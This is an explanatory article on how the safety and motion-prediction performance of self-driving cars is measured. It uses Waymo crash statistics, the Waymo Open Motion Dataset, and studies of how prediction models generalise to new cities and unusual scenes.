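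Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of that distance, but they include at least one fatal crash. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal data through 2024. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Its serious-injury category, which includes deaths, works out to about three crashes, so probably one to three were fatal.

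Each fatal crash raises the distance a fleet must drive to show that it does better than human drivers. With no fatal crashes, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is 3.00. The limit rises to 4.74 with one, 6.30 with two and 7.75 with three. Dividing the limit by the human rate of fatal crashes per mile gives the miles needed.

The RAND benchmark is also a poor comparison for Waymo, because it counts deaths on all US roads, including freeways. In the IIHS data, which provide a closer benchmark, human drivers in the four urban areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes away from freeways, or 2.21 per 100 million miles.

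| Fatal crashes | Upper limit per 100 million miles, after 271.3 million | Miles needed against 1.09 | Miles needed against 2.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million | 352 million |

If the San Francisco crash was the only fatal one, Waymo has already driven far enough to show a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers on similar streets. With two fatal crashes it would be just short, and with three it would need about 80 million more miles without another. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result on deaths. The count also includes crashes regardless of fault, even though a car waiting at a traffic light can do little about a speeding driver behind it.

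### What a fleet record shows about a prediction model

A crash record reflects the combined effect of everything that helps the car avoid crashes: perception, prediction, planning, onboard safety checks, remote staff, route choice and the care taken by other drivers. Its great advantage over a prediction score is that it doesn't rely on the assumption that a smaller error in metres leads to safer driving. But a good record cannot show which of these factors was responsible. A car with a weak prediction model and a cautious planner could have the same crash rate as a car with an excellent model and a less cautious planner.

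The crash record can still put an upper limit on the number of crashes caused mainly by prediction errors. The IIHS researchers judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes, or about one per five million miles. If those judgements are right, wrong predictions were the main cause of at most 10 crashes. They may have played a smaller part in others, as in Cruise's 2022 left-turn crash, or caused failures that did not lead to a crash.

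The record is also an average over many software releases. If one release drove 10 million of Waymo's 271.3 million miles and had three times the usual rate of injury crashes, it would add about 13 crashes to roughly 183, and the overall reduction would fall from 82% to 81%. Someone looking at that release separately would see about 20 injury crashes where they expected seven, which is a clear warning. Serious-injury crashes are too rare to reveal the problem this way. At Waymo's present rate, 10 million miles should produce about 0.1 of them, so even a release that doubled the risk would have an 80% chance of producing none.

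Waymo defends pooling its releases by noting that smaller samples make results less certain and that researchers often group several manufacturers to study a technology such as automatic braking. Pooling is a sensible way to measure the fleet's effect so far. To approve a new release, Waymo relies on separate tests and a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to deploy. The crash record is then a check on whether that process worked.

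In a new city, too, the evidence arrives only after the cars have driven the miles. The IIHS study had only two crashes in Austin and no clear result there. Waymo's page now reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin over 21 million miles, so good performance elsewhere was a reasonable guide. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. The same 100% reduction in Los Angeles is stronger evidence, because human drivers would have had about ten there.

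## The Waymo Open Motion Dataset as a public test

A public benchmark, unlike a fleet's crash record, scores only predictions, using recorded scenes that any researcher can download. Waymo released the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in 2021 and runs its prediction contests on it. It is one of the most widely used public benchmarks.

### From the street to the test set

Waymo's cars recorded the data in San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View, Los Angeles, Detroit and Seattle. Most driving is uneventful, so the dataset's makers mined the logs for interactions. They wrote simple conditions by hand, such as one road user changing lanes or two paths crossing within a certain time, and combined them into database queries (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021, *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*). The queries covered nine situations: merges, lane changes, unprotected turns,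 left turns at intersections, right turns at intersections, vehicles meeting pedestrians, vehicles meeting cyclists, road users coming close together, and high accelerations.

Waymo cut a 20-second segment around each matching interaction, with the interaction near the middle. The dataset has 103,354 segments, or 574 hours, from 1,750 km of road. Waymo's scaling study on private data used almost 800 times as much driving.

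Labelling every road user by hand would have cost too much, so Waymo used software. After the drive, a detector finds the objects in each lidar scan, a tracker links them from scan to scan, and a third program refines each object's position using every scan in which it appears, including later ones. Ettinger and colleagues checked the results on five recordings and found the software about as accurate as human labellers.

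They cut the segments into nine-second scenes and used 70% of the data for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 530,000 scenes. Together the scenes last over 1,300 hours, more than twice as long as the recordings they come from, which means that many of them cover the same seconds of traffic.

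Researchers get all of each training and validation scene, but only the first second of each test scene. The selection of road users to forecast favours those that turn or change speed. Simply extending each vehicle's current motion gave an average error of 11 m. The best of the simple neural networks in the 2021 paper could offer six paths, and the closest path was off by 1.34 m on average (a measure called minADE). In a harder version of the test, the model must predict two interacting road users jointly.

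### How the server scores an entry

A team runs its model on the test scenes and uploads the predicted positions at half-second intervals. Waymo's server compares them with the actual positions, which are hidden from the teams, and posts the scores on a leaderboard. The limit of three test submissions in 30 days matters because every score reveals a little about the hidden answers. A team that could submit thousands of slightly different models could pick one that suited the test scenes by luck. Teams can use the validation set as often as they like, and the scoring code is public.

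Waymo ranks entries by soft mAP (mean average precision), which the server calculates as follows:

1. It sorts the road users into eight types by what they did: stationary, straight, straight-left, straight-right, left turn, right turn, left U-turn and right U-turn.
2. For each type, it lists all the predicted paths from most to least confident. A path is correct if it ends within the limits that define a miss. If several paths for one road user are correct, only the most confident counts, and the others are ignored.
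3. It works down the list, calculating precision (the share of paths so far that are correct) and recall (the share of road users for whom a correct path has appeared). The average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall.
4. It averages the results for the eight types.

The model gave the pedestrian at the kerb a 0.05 probability of crossing. If that was the least likely of the six paths, five wrong paths rank above it, and the average precision for this pedestrian alone is 1/6. If crossing had been the most likely path, the average precision would be 1. The minFDE is 0.8 m in both cases. Ettinger and colleagues also found that minADE kept improving as they allowed the model more paths, while mAP levelled off.

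Soft mAP weights U-turns and driving straight equally, so common behaviour cannot dominate the score. But the score does not depend on whether a predicted path crosses the self-driving car's own path.

Argoverse 2 is the other common benchmark. Argo AI, another self-driving company, recorded the data with its test fleet, according to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026). *Beyond Features* (Demmler, Häringer and colleagues, 2025) compares the two datasets on many of the points below.

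| | Waymo Open Motion Dataset | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| US cities | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View, Los Angeles, Detroit, Seattle | Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, Washington, D.C. |
| Size | 103,354 segments of 20 s (574 hours) | 250,000 scenes of 11 s (763 hours) |
| Road covered | 1,750 km | 2,220 km |
| History and forecast | 1 s and 8 s | 5 s and 6 s |
| Training, validation, test | 70%, 15%, 15% | 80%, 10%, 10% |
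| Types of road user scored | 3 | 5 |
| Traffic light states | Yes, with many gaps | No |
| Score that uses confidence | Soft mAP | Brier-minFDE |

### Flaws that outsiders found

Because Waymo published the data, Yan and colleagues at the University of Michigan could check its traffic-light records. About two thirds of the scenes involve an intersection with signals, but 71.7% of the signal states were missing or unknown, mainly because a car's cameras often miss the lights facing other roads. Some of the recorded states were also wrong. In one scene, several waiting vehicles crossed the stop line while the data showed a red light.

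Yan and colleagues inferred the missing traffic-light states from how vehicles moved and from the standard rules that prevent conflicting directions from having a green light at the same time. This lowered the estimated share of vehicles running a red light from 15.7% to 2.9%, and they published the corrected data.

The original 15.7% is implausibly high, so the flaw is real. The fall to 2.9% is weaker evidence that the new light states are right, because the method chooses states that fit the traffic and then uses the same traffic to check them. The method might also relabel a light as green when a driver actually ran a red, which would remove a case that matters for safety.

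In the 2021 paper, adding signal states to the most complete version of the neural network reduced its minADE for vehicles only from 1.36 m to 1.34 m. The gaps that Yan and colleagues found may partly explain why the improvement was so small, and an outsider could not have discovered such gaps in a private log.

In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared the dataset with separate footage of driverless robotaxis, which they filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix in January 2023. When a light turned green, the robotaxis crossed the line about two seconds after the human-driven car ahead, a shorter gap than any in Waymo's dataset. The filmed robotaxis braked to a stop behind another vehicle 38 times, and five of those stops were also very unlike the stops in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the dataset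 contains too few short gaps and sudden stops.

The helicopter study has only seven of those robotaxi gaps, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the software, streets and measuring methods all differed. Waymo states in its *FAQ* that the dataset mixes manual and autonomous driving without labels, so some of the dataset's "robotaxis" probably had a person driving.

Their comparison of human drivers avoids this problem. In the dataset, the second car in a queue crossed the line an average of 2.89 seconds after the first, compared with 2.31 seconds in an earlier study that used traffic cameras. The dataset's gaps were longer at every position in the queue. The earlier study covered only three intersections, so the choice of streets could explain some of the difference. Smoothing the recorded tracks could also explain some of it, because smoothing can blur the moment a car starts or brakes.

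### What the dataset leaves out

Waymo decided which scenes to release and how to process them. The clips have stayed the same since 2021, although later versions added lidar, camera features and better maps. A model can therefore do well on the benchmark without being tested on any change in traffic since then.

Mining makes the test harder but removes the information needed to calculate a failure rate on the road. Suppose one type of scene makes up 10% of the dataset, and Waymo kept every example it found. That type would take up 0.1% of time on the road if Waymo searched 100 times as much driving as it released, but 0.01% if it searched 1,000 times as much. Ettinger and colleagues describe the searched data as "orders of magnitude larger" than the dataset, which is consistent with either figure.

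The dataset probably contains almost no crashes. None of the nine mined situations is a collision, and 574 hours is too short to expect one by chance. At an average of 20 mph, the recording cars would have covered about 11,500 miles. Human drivers in the IIHS study had 4.06 crashes per million miles, which implies about 0.05 crashes over that distance. Searching for close encounters raises the odds of including a crash, and other vehicles in view might crash, but testing predictions in the seconds before an impact requires other data.

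Waymo's licence allows research, teaching and publication. It forbids anyone to operate a vehicle using the data or a model trained on it, even if the model is only a temporary stand-in on a test track. It also excludes work aimed at litigation or enforcement, so a regulator building a case against an operator would need a different licence, which Waymo invites people to request.

Companies have little reason to enter the models they use in their cars, and the contest rules would usually bar those models. For the 2025 interaction prediction contest, teams could train only on Waymo's public data, apart from three image datasets and models that were already public. The version of Cruise's DriveGPT that was first trained on private logs would not have qualified. The rule is sensible for a contest between methods, because otherwise the company with the most logs would have a large advantage,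 but it means the leaderboard cannot show which company's cars predict best.

Waymo says researchers cannot use the dataset to evaluate real-life vehicle performance. The company has an interest in saying so, but there is a good reason for that answer, since the dataset does not label driving as manual or autonomous.

### Replacing clean inputs with real ones

The benchmark's cleaned-up tracks also give models better information than a car has on the road. Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023) measured how much this can matter in *Challenges of Using Real-World Sensory Inputs for Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving*. They took AgentFormer, a prediction model trained on clean data, and replaced the clean tracks with the output of several perception systems, using nuScenes, a public dataset from Boston and Singapore.

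The table shows some of the results with five predicted paths per road user. The share of road users missed is calculated from the error counts in the paper. Forecasting mAP, the paper's main combined score, penalises the perception system for missing or inventing objects, and counts a forecast as wrong if it ends more than 4 m from the object's actual position.

| Source of the tracks | Road users missed | Forecasting mAP | minADE | Miss rate (4 m) |
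|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0% | 0.343 | 1.89 m | 36% |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 49% | 0.112 | 2.10 m | 41% |
| UniAD (cameras) | 69% | 0.069 | 2.53 m | 38% |
| MUTR3D, smaller version (cameras) | 65% | 0.042 | 3.99 m | 46% |

With CenterPoint, minADE rose by only 12%, but forecasting mAP fell by two thirds. This is because minADE and the miss rate cover only the road users that the perception system found. If the system overlooks a truck, there is no forecast to score, so the average error stays the same even though a planner would have no warning of the truck.

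The researchers also added artificial errors one type at a time. Small errors in the objects' positions did the most damage, while mixing up the identities of nearby objects made little difference.

Maps had a large effect too. AgentFormer had a miss rate of 32% with the original detailed map, 64% with a map that software had estimated from sensor data, and 67% with no map. Retraining the model on the estimated maps lowered the rate to 39%, but retraining it with no map gave 40%, so the estimated maps added very little.

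These losses are not estimates for Waymo's cars, because the perception systems date from 2020 to 2023, AgentFormer did not train on their errors, and a robotaxi with several lidars and a prepared map should do better. But the experiments show that a test on clean inputs can miss most of the problem. This is a strong argument for private tests, in which an operator can score its model on the tracks its own cars produced while driving. Outsiders can run their own perception software on the lidar that Waymo now includes for the first second of each scene, but they cannot reproduce the tracks Waymo's system would have produced.

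### Whether companies' internal data are richer

Demmler and colleagues, most of them at the car supplier Bosch, expected public datasets to be "most likely less detailed" than the versions companies use internally. Because they had their own recordings, they could test whether the missing detail matters. Their L4 Motion Forecasting dataset contains 274 hours of driving from Stuttgart, Germany, and Sunnyvale, California. It uses the same format as Argoverse 2 but adds speed limits, stop lines, parking lanes, the size of each object, and measurements such as the object's distance from a crossing.

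Demmler and colleagues trained a leading prediction model, QCNet, with different combinations of these extras, and none helped noticeably. The minFDE was 0.69 m and the miss rate was 7%, whether the model had all the extras or only the information in Argoverse 2. They conclude that the public format is sufficient, either because the model can already infer the extra information or because it cannot use it.

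If the explanation is that the model cannot use stop lines, a better design might, and a company with stop lines in its data would then benefit. An average over the whole test set could also hide an improvement in a few unusual scenes, although the researchers looked at one roundabout where stop lines should have helped and saw no major difference. They did not test raw sensor data, which might show a turn signal or a pedestrian looking at a phone. Their result is good evidence that a richer map does not give current models a large advantage, but it does not show how much companies gain from private camera images or from having more data.

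### Leaderboards in 2026

Waymo is not running formal contests in 2026, although its leaderboards still accept entries, according to Waymo's *Challenges*. On Argoverse 2, progress on the usual six-path scores has slowed. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) compares single models, leaving out entries that combine several. In that comparison, QCNet, from 2023, has a minFDE of 1.29 m. Later models have slightly lower values, with 1.23 m for SmartRefine, 1.17 m for DeMo and 1.16 m for DONUT.

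Gaps this small can still be larger than sampling error. Argoverse 2 has 24,984 test scenes, according to *LANet* (2025). If the scenes are independent, a miss rate of 14% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. DeMo's miss rate is 13% and DONUT's is 14%, but these figures are rounded, so the gap before rounding could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly two points.

Models still make large errors on the benchmark when they can predict only one path. DeMo's final error is 3.74 m and DONUT's is 4.06 m, though some of that error may be unavoidable.

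The best scores on Waymo's leaderboard are also well below the maximum. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) lists a top soft mAP of 0.497 out of a possible 1 on the 2024 benchmark, for MTR v3, which combined several models and used lidar. The next two entries in its comparison scored 0.474 and 0.473. The order depends on the metric, though. Combining several versions of the paper's own model raised its soft mAP from 0.449 to 0.474 but worsened its minADE from 0.53 m to 0.57 m. In 2024, Waymo also changed how it sorts paths into types, which slightly altered the mAP scores, so entries from before and after the change are not exactly comparable.

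Newer public data cover more of the driving task. In 2025 Waymo released its End-to-End Driving Dataset, which has 5,000 segments of 20 seconds each from eight cameras, along with route directions like those from a navigation app. A model has to plan the car's own path for the next five seconds. The test is still open-loop, but people scored three possible paths for each test case from 0 to 10, so a model can do well with a plan that differs from what the recorded car did.

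Some researchers now combine this public test with private data. *VL-DPO* (2026) trained a model on a large internal dataset before adapting it to Waymo's driving scenes. The paper also used proprietary software to add road layouts, traffic lights and the past tracks of other road users to those scenes. Outsiders can download Waymo's recordings, but they cannot rerun the experiment without the internal dataset and proprietary software.

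## Testing models on datasets they were not trained on

The Waymo and Argoverse 2 leaderboards use in-distribution tests, as Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) note in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*. Researchers can test a model more strictly by training it on one dataset and scoring it on another. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the generalisation gap.

### One format for several datasets

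UniTraj, the framework by Feng and colleagues, makes such tests practical. As well as using the shared file format, it removes many of the remaining differences between the datasets. It gives every scene the same length, which in these experiments was two seconds of history and six of future. It leaves out heights and vehicle sizes, because some datasets lack them, and represents lanes as series of points half a metre apart. Feng and colleagues scored forecasts for vehicles only.

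They describe the collection as more than 2 million examples and 1,337 hours of driving from 15 cities. Waymo's scaling study used about 330 times as many hours of private logs. However, the 1,337-hour total seems to leave out nuPlan, a 1,282-hour dataset also in the framework, because it is exactly the sum of Waymo's 574 public hours and Argoverse 2's 763. Including nuPlan would lower the ratio to about 170.

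The table gives the Brier-minFDE of MTR, a prediction model with 60 million parameters that won Waymo's 2022 contest. Lower is better.

| Training data | Examples | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1.8 million | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2.0 million | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

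Comparisons within a column of the table are the fairest, because every model in a column was tested on the same scenes. On Argoverse 2, the Waymo-trained model's error was 75% higher than that of the model trained on Argoverse 2 itself. On Waymo, the Argoverse 2-trained model's error was 120% higher than that of the Waymo-trained model. Two other models, Wayformer and AutoBot, also did worse on every dataset they were not trained on.

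Comparing one model's error across datasets can mislead, because the datasets differ in difficulty and a higher error may not mean the model transferred badly. The Waymo-trained model's error was 46% higher on nuScenes than on Waymo's own scenes, but the model trained on nuScenes did only slightly better on nuScenes, partly because it had so few examples to learn from.

Newer models have not closed the gap. *RetroMotion* (2025) trained a more recent model on Waymo and tested it on Argoverse 2. The model's Brier-minFDE was 3.51, within the range of 3.23 to 3.63 for the three older models, but its miss rate was lower, at 31% compared with 40% to 45%.

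Some of this gap could come from differences in sensors or labelling that remain after the conversion. Feng and colleagues therefore also tested transfer between cities within nuPlan, using AutoBot, a much smaller model, and training a separate version on 10,000 examples from each city. In Pittsburgh, the version trained there scored 2.4 (lower is better) and the one trained in Boston scored 4.1, which is 71% worse. In Boston, the Pittsburgh version was only 23% worse than the local one (2.7 against 2.2). The Singapore version did badly in both American cities, as expected given that Singapore drives on the left.

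This is better evidence that location matters, since the data format and labelling stayed the same. It probably overstates how much performance a large operator would lose, because 10,000 examples is very little training data.

### Variety as well as size

Pooling the datasets cut MTR's error on nuScenes by 21% (bottom row of the table), which put MTR first on that dataset's public leaderboard at the time. Its error fell by 4% on Argoverse 2 and stayed the same on Waymo. *DeepUrban* (2026) also reports that adding drone recordings from Munich to nuScenes cut prediction and planning errors by up to 44%.

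Much of MTR's improvement on nuScenes came on manoeuvres that are rare in the dataset. Its error for right U-turns fell from 8.13 to 2.98. But in the hardest group of scenes, where the vehicle ended up 50 to 100 m from the position predicted by a simple extrapolation of its past track, the error barely changed, from 4.25 to 4.20.

The pooled model was trained on scenes from all three datasets, so its scores are in-distribution results. They are a good reason to add outside data to local data, but they do not show how the model would perform on a fourth dataset.

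Waymo's advantage as a training set comes from more than its size. When Feng and colleagues trained separate versions of AutoBot on 30,000 examples from each dataset, the Waymo version still transferred best. It scored 4.42 on nuScenes, where the Argoverse 2 version scored 4.67, and 4.04 on Argoverse 2, where the nuScenes version scored 4.48 (lower is better). Feng and colleagues attribute this to the variety of Waymo's data, which has about twice the share of left and right turns and far fewer easy scenes.

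In one experiment, AutoBot scored 2.90 on Argoverse 2 after training on 30,000 local examples. In another, it scored a worse 3.23 after training on 1.8 million examples from Waymo. Sixty times as much data from elsewhere did not make up for the lack of local data. The same was true on nuScenes (3.38 against 3.73). AutoBot may be too small to make full use of 1.8 million examples, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model trained on a very large private log will perform well in a new setting.

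*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) reports that 63,000 scenes from varied places prepared a model for Argoverse 2 better than 200,000 scenes from a single area. The model predicts an internal summary of the coming scene rather than the paths of road users, so the result may not apply to models that predict paths.

Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, built the physics of steering and acceleration into a model so that it would depend less on local habits. When they trained it on about 35,000 scenes from Pittsburgh and tested it on nuScenes, which comes from Boston and Singapore, its Brier-minFDE was 13% lower than the best competitor's. The gap was only 2% when they trained on about 49,000 Waymo scenes and tested on nuPlan. They suggest that ordinary models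 transfer well when they have enough data. But the two training sets were similar in size, so it may matter more that Waymo's scenes came from six cities instead of one. The explanation is uncertain because the tests also differed.

### When more data seemed to transfer worse

Yao and colleagues trained three models on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Waymo's dataset. They then trained the same designs on Waymo and tested them on Argoverse 2, where all three lost much of their accuracy. They had expected Waymo to prepare models better, because it provided 472,000 training scenes and Argoverse 2 provided 200,000.

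The largest of the three, QCNet, had a minADE over six paths of 0.344 m on Waymo's scenes. On Argoverse 2, its error roughly doubled to 0.695 m. EP, a much smaller model that Yao and colleagues designed, describes movements as smooth curves instead of lists of points. Its error rose by 70%, from 0.359 m on Waymo's scenes to 0.611 m on Argoverse 2.

The two models also changed order, with QCNet slightly better on familiar data and EP clearly better on unfamiliar data. A company that compared them on held-out data from its own logs would have picked QCNet, the model that did worse on unfamiliar data. The comparison was not quite even, because QCNet ran out of memory on Waymo's complicated maps and the researchers had to limit it to 50 road users and 80 map elements per scene. They suspect that this hurt its ability to transfer.

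Surprisingly, the error of EP's single most likely path fell by 2% when the model moved from Argoverse 2 to Waymo, but rose by 78% in the other direction. Yao and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference.

The first is that making the datasets match made Waymo's task easier. To give models five seconds of history, as Argoverse 2 does, the researchers started the forecast about four seconds later in each Waymo scene. If the interaction that led Waymo to select the scene happened in those four seconds, it became part of the model's input, and the model only had to forecast what followed. A model trained on this easier task may then perform poorly on Argoverse 2, where it still has to forecast the difficult part.

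The second possible reason is noise. Waymo's recorded tracks are cleaner than Argoverse 2's, according to the group's earlier work. A model trained on noisy tracks may still predict well on clean ones, while small errors in position may worsen the predictions of a model trained only on clean tracks.

Comparing models on the same test scenes makes the result less surprising. The figures below are for EP's most likely path.

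| Test scenes | Trained on Waymo | Trained on Argoverse 2 | Penalty for training elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.821 m | 1.139 m | 39% |
| Argoverse 2 | 1.464 m | 1.161 m | 26% |

On this measure, training on Waymo's data transferred better, which agrees with UniTraj. The 78% rise came largely from moving to a harder test, as the first explanation implies. But a substantial penalty remains, since QCNet's 0.695 m on Argoverse 2 is 74% worse than the 0.400 m it achieved after training there.

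Both suspected causes involve how people selected and processed the recordings. Yao and colleagues report some experimental support for the first but leave both open, because they could not change one property of a dataset at a time. Their experiment therefore cannot show how much accuracy a model would lose if one company's cars, with the same sensors and software, began driving in a new city.

### Estimating the gap in advance

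The largest study of the gap's causes covers 24 datasets, from traffic on US highways to pedestrians in Cyprus. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) trained a reduced version of QCNet on each dataset and tested it on the other 23, which gave 552 pairs. They then checked whether a measure of the difference between two datasets could predict the error.

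To build the measure, they trained a separate network to summarise each road user's situation as 32 numbers. A whole dataset then becomes a cloud of points, which they describe by its centre and its spread. They compare two clouds P and Q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = the average, over points drawn from P, of ln(P's probability density / Q's probability density)

The divergence is large when P often contains situations that are very rare in Q, so it depends on which dataset is P. It was 358 with nuScenes as P and Waymo as Q, and 36,602 with the two swapped. Waymo's data cover most of what happens in nuScenes, but nuScenes covers little of what happens in Waymo's data. This fits the UniTraj table, where the nuScenes-trained model had its worst result on Waymo.

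Across all 552 pairs, the rank correlation between divergence and error was 0.81, where 1 means both put the pairs in the same order. A simple comparison of average speeds reached 0.62. The correlation is high partly because the mix of datasets is so extreme, since nobody would expect a model of pedestrians to work on a motorway. The overall correlation doesn't show whether the measure could handle the harder task of ranking two American cities for a robotaxi company.

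### Withholding unusual scenes from one dataset

Researchers can also create an unfamiliar test from a single dataset by changing how they split it. They score every scene on a chosen property, train the model on the ordinary scenes and test it on the extreme ones. The training and test scenes then share the same sensors, maps and processing.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, did this with about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's public dataset. They made one random division for comparison and three deliberate ones:

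- **Bystanders.** Human annotators had marked which road users affected what the recording car did. The researchers treated the rest as bystanders, withheld the 15% of scenes with the most of them, and deleted the bystanders from those scenes before testing.
- **Safety relevance.** They withheld the 15% of scenes with the highest danger scores, using a method adapted from *SafeShift* (2023) to take the recording car's point of view.
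- **Road layout.** They converted each map into a network, grouped similar networks and withheld the most distinctive groups, which were mostly long, straight roads with few crossings.

Five models, including a simple one that ignored the map and all other traffic, were trained on each division. The table shows the average change from familiar validation scenes to withheld test scenes. A collision here means a predicted path came within 0.25 m of another road user's actual path.

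| Withheld scenes | minFDE | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | up 0.6% | down 0.2% |
| Most bystanders, then deleted | up 21% | down 22% |
| Highest safety relevance | up 11% | up 26% |
| Distinctive road layouts | up 13% | down 5% |

The random division produced almost no change, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed all three weaknesses.

In the bystander test, the predictions became less accurate but appeared to cause 22% fewer collisions, probably because the researchers had removed many of the road users that a predicted path could hit. Even a badly wrong path causes no collision if it crosses empty space. The drop is therefore not evidence that the models had become safer. A collision rate depends on how much traffic there is to collide with, which is also one reason that crash rates differ from city to city.

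The 21% rise in minFDE is also hard to interpret because the test changed two things at once. The scenes came from busier places, and people who had no effect on the car had been deleted from them. Deleting those people should leave the correct forecast unchanged, so a perfect model would score the same with or without them. The experiment does not show how much of the rise came from the deletions and how much from the busier places.

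The safety-relevance test is the most worrying of the three for an operator because it had the smallest rise in minFDE but the only large rise in collisions. A company that tracked only distance errors would have seen performance worsen by 11% and might have considered that tolerable.

Smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, because Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per division. Even in the random division, individual models' collision rates changed by between −7% and +4%, so the 5% fall for unusual road layouts is weak evidence of a real effect. The changes of 22% and 26% are well outside that range.

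A model's error can also rise by only a small percentage because the model was inaccurate to begin with. In the safety-relevance test, the simple model's minFDE rose by 3%, from 10.96 m to 11.29 m, while Wayformer's rose by 11%, from 2.11 m to 2.36 m.

### Scooters in Taiwan

All the data in *ControlledShifts* come from American streets. *HetroD* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on much less familiar traffic, filmed with drones at six busy places in Taiwan. Its 17.5 hours of recordings contain about 65,400 tracks, 70% of them from pedestrians, cyclists and riders of scooters or motorcycles. Scooters outnumber cars, and riders squeeze between lanes, overtake aggressively and make hook turns, in which they cross a junction in two stages instead of turning directly across traffic.

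MTR, trained on part of Waymo's dataset, had a Brier-minFDE of 2.28 on Waymo's scenes and 6.71 on HetroD. Its error was highest for two-wheelers, at 8.69, compared with 3.64 for cars and other larger vehicles. It was lowest for pedestrians, at 2.85, mainly because they do not walk far in the period being predicted.

Unfamiliar scooters cannot be the whole explanation, since a version of MTR trained on HetroD scored 0.83 for the larger vehicles. Chen and colleagues suspect that the camera's position matters. A drone records everyone continuously, while a car's sensors miss people behind other vehicles, so the car's recorded tracks often have gaps. MTR did much better on HetroD (3.30) after training on SinD, a small drone dataset from China. But SinD also has many two-wheelers and pedestrians, so this result fits either explanation.

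The researchers also divided HetroD in three ways, and these results are more relevant to private logs. With training and test scenes from the same six places, MTR's error was 0.44. When the test scenes came from places not in the training data, its error rose to 1.17, an increase of 166%, and Wayformer's error doubled. When the researchers trained on the morning rush hour and tested on late morning, the errors hardly changed.

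Randomly splitting logs from a fixed set of streets can therefore make a model look more than twice as accurate as it would be a few streets away. The result for different times of day is reassuring only over a few hours and does not cover a new season, a rebuilt junction or a change in how people drive.

### What an operator could test in private

A company that tests a model on a random sample held back from its own logs is running an in-distribution test, even if the sample contains millions of scenes. This is the main weakness of the private tests companies have published so far.

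The company does not have to release its logs to do better. It could divide them as the academic researchers did and publish the results. The logs that Baniodeh and colleagues used include Los Angeles, so Waymo could train one model without that city and another with it, then test both there:

gap = (error of the model trained without the city / error of the model trained with it) − 1

Both models should train on the same number of examples, because otherwise the first would be at a disadvantage from having less data. The company could repeat the test for each city and report the worst result beside the average. It could do the same for snow, roadworks or the most dangerous 15% of scenes.

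The self-driving group at the Russian company Yandex divided its data this way for *Shifts* (2021), releasing training scenes from Moscow and separate test scenes from other places and weather conditions. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) uses the dataset to test a method for detecting when driving conditions differ from those in a prediction model's training data. The unfamiliar scenes in that study come from Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv and include rain, sleet and snow.

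Yandex published its data as well as the split, but a company that published only its results would reveal little to its rivals. A percentage drop in performance for a city withheld from training does not show where the model fails or how the sensors work. To make the figure useful, the company would also have to publish the absolute errors, the number of scenes and the rule it used to split them. It should fix that rule before seeing the results, because otherwise it could try twenty splits and publish only the most favorable result.

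Testing on a city left out of training, such as Los Angeles, requires a separate model, because the company has normally trained the model in its cars on data from all its cities. The test therefore measures how well models trained with the company's method perform in a new city. The result is a forecast for the next launch, but much weaker evidence about the software already on the road.

### Does a model need to work anywhere else?

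A company can reply that most of this is irrelevant to its cars, which drive only within their operational design domain (ODD), on streets it has mapped and recorded many times. A robotaxi in Phoenix does not need to forecast scooters in Taiwan. If training and test data come from the streets where the cars will drive, an in-distribution test is the right one, and HetroD's 0.44 is more relevant than its 1.17.

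This is a strong reply for an established service. UniTraj also supports it, having found that training on a modest amount of local data worked better than training on a very large amount from elsewhere. A company that collects logs in every city before it launches there is using the most effective remedy these studies have found.

The reply is weaker for a company that is expanding, because the ODD then grows to include streets on which the model has no record. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) say that companies usually record human drivers in the new city and train the system further on the recordings, which is slow and expensive. They tested a model without that step by having it drive a car in simulation. After training in Boston, it reached its goal in 42% of test scenes from Singapore. Its success rate rose to over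 90% after it practised in a simulator built from Singapore's map, with basic facts such as speed limits and traffic density but no recordings of local drivers.

The first figure shows how badly a model can fail in a new place, although Singapore is an extreme case and the model had learned from only 3,200 scenes. The second suggests that much of the problem lies in the road layout, which a company can learn before it records any traffic. But success meant reaching a goal within nine seconds, and a model that fails in up to a tenth of such short scenes is far from ready to carry passengers.

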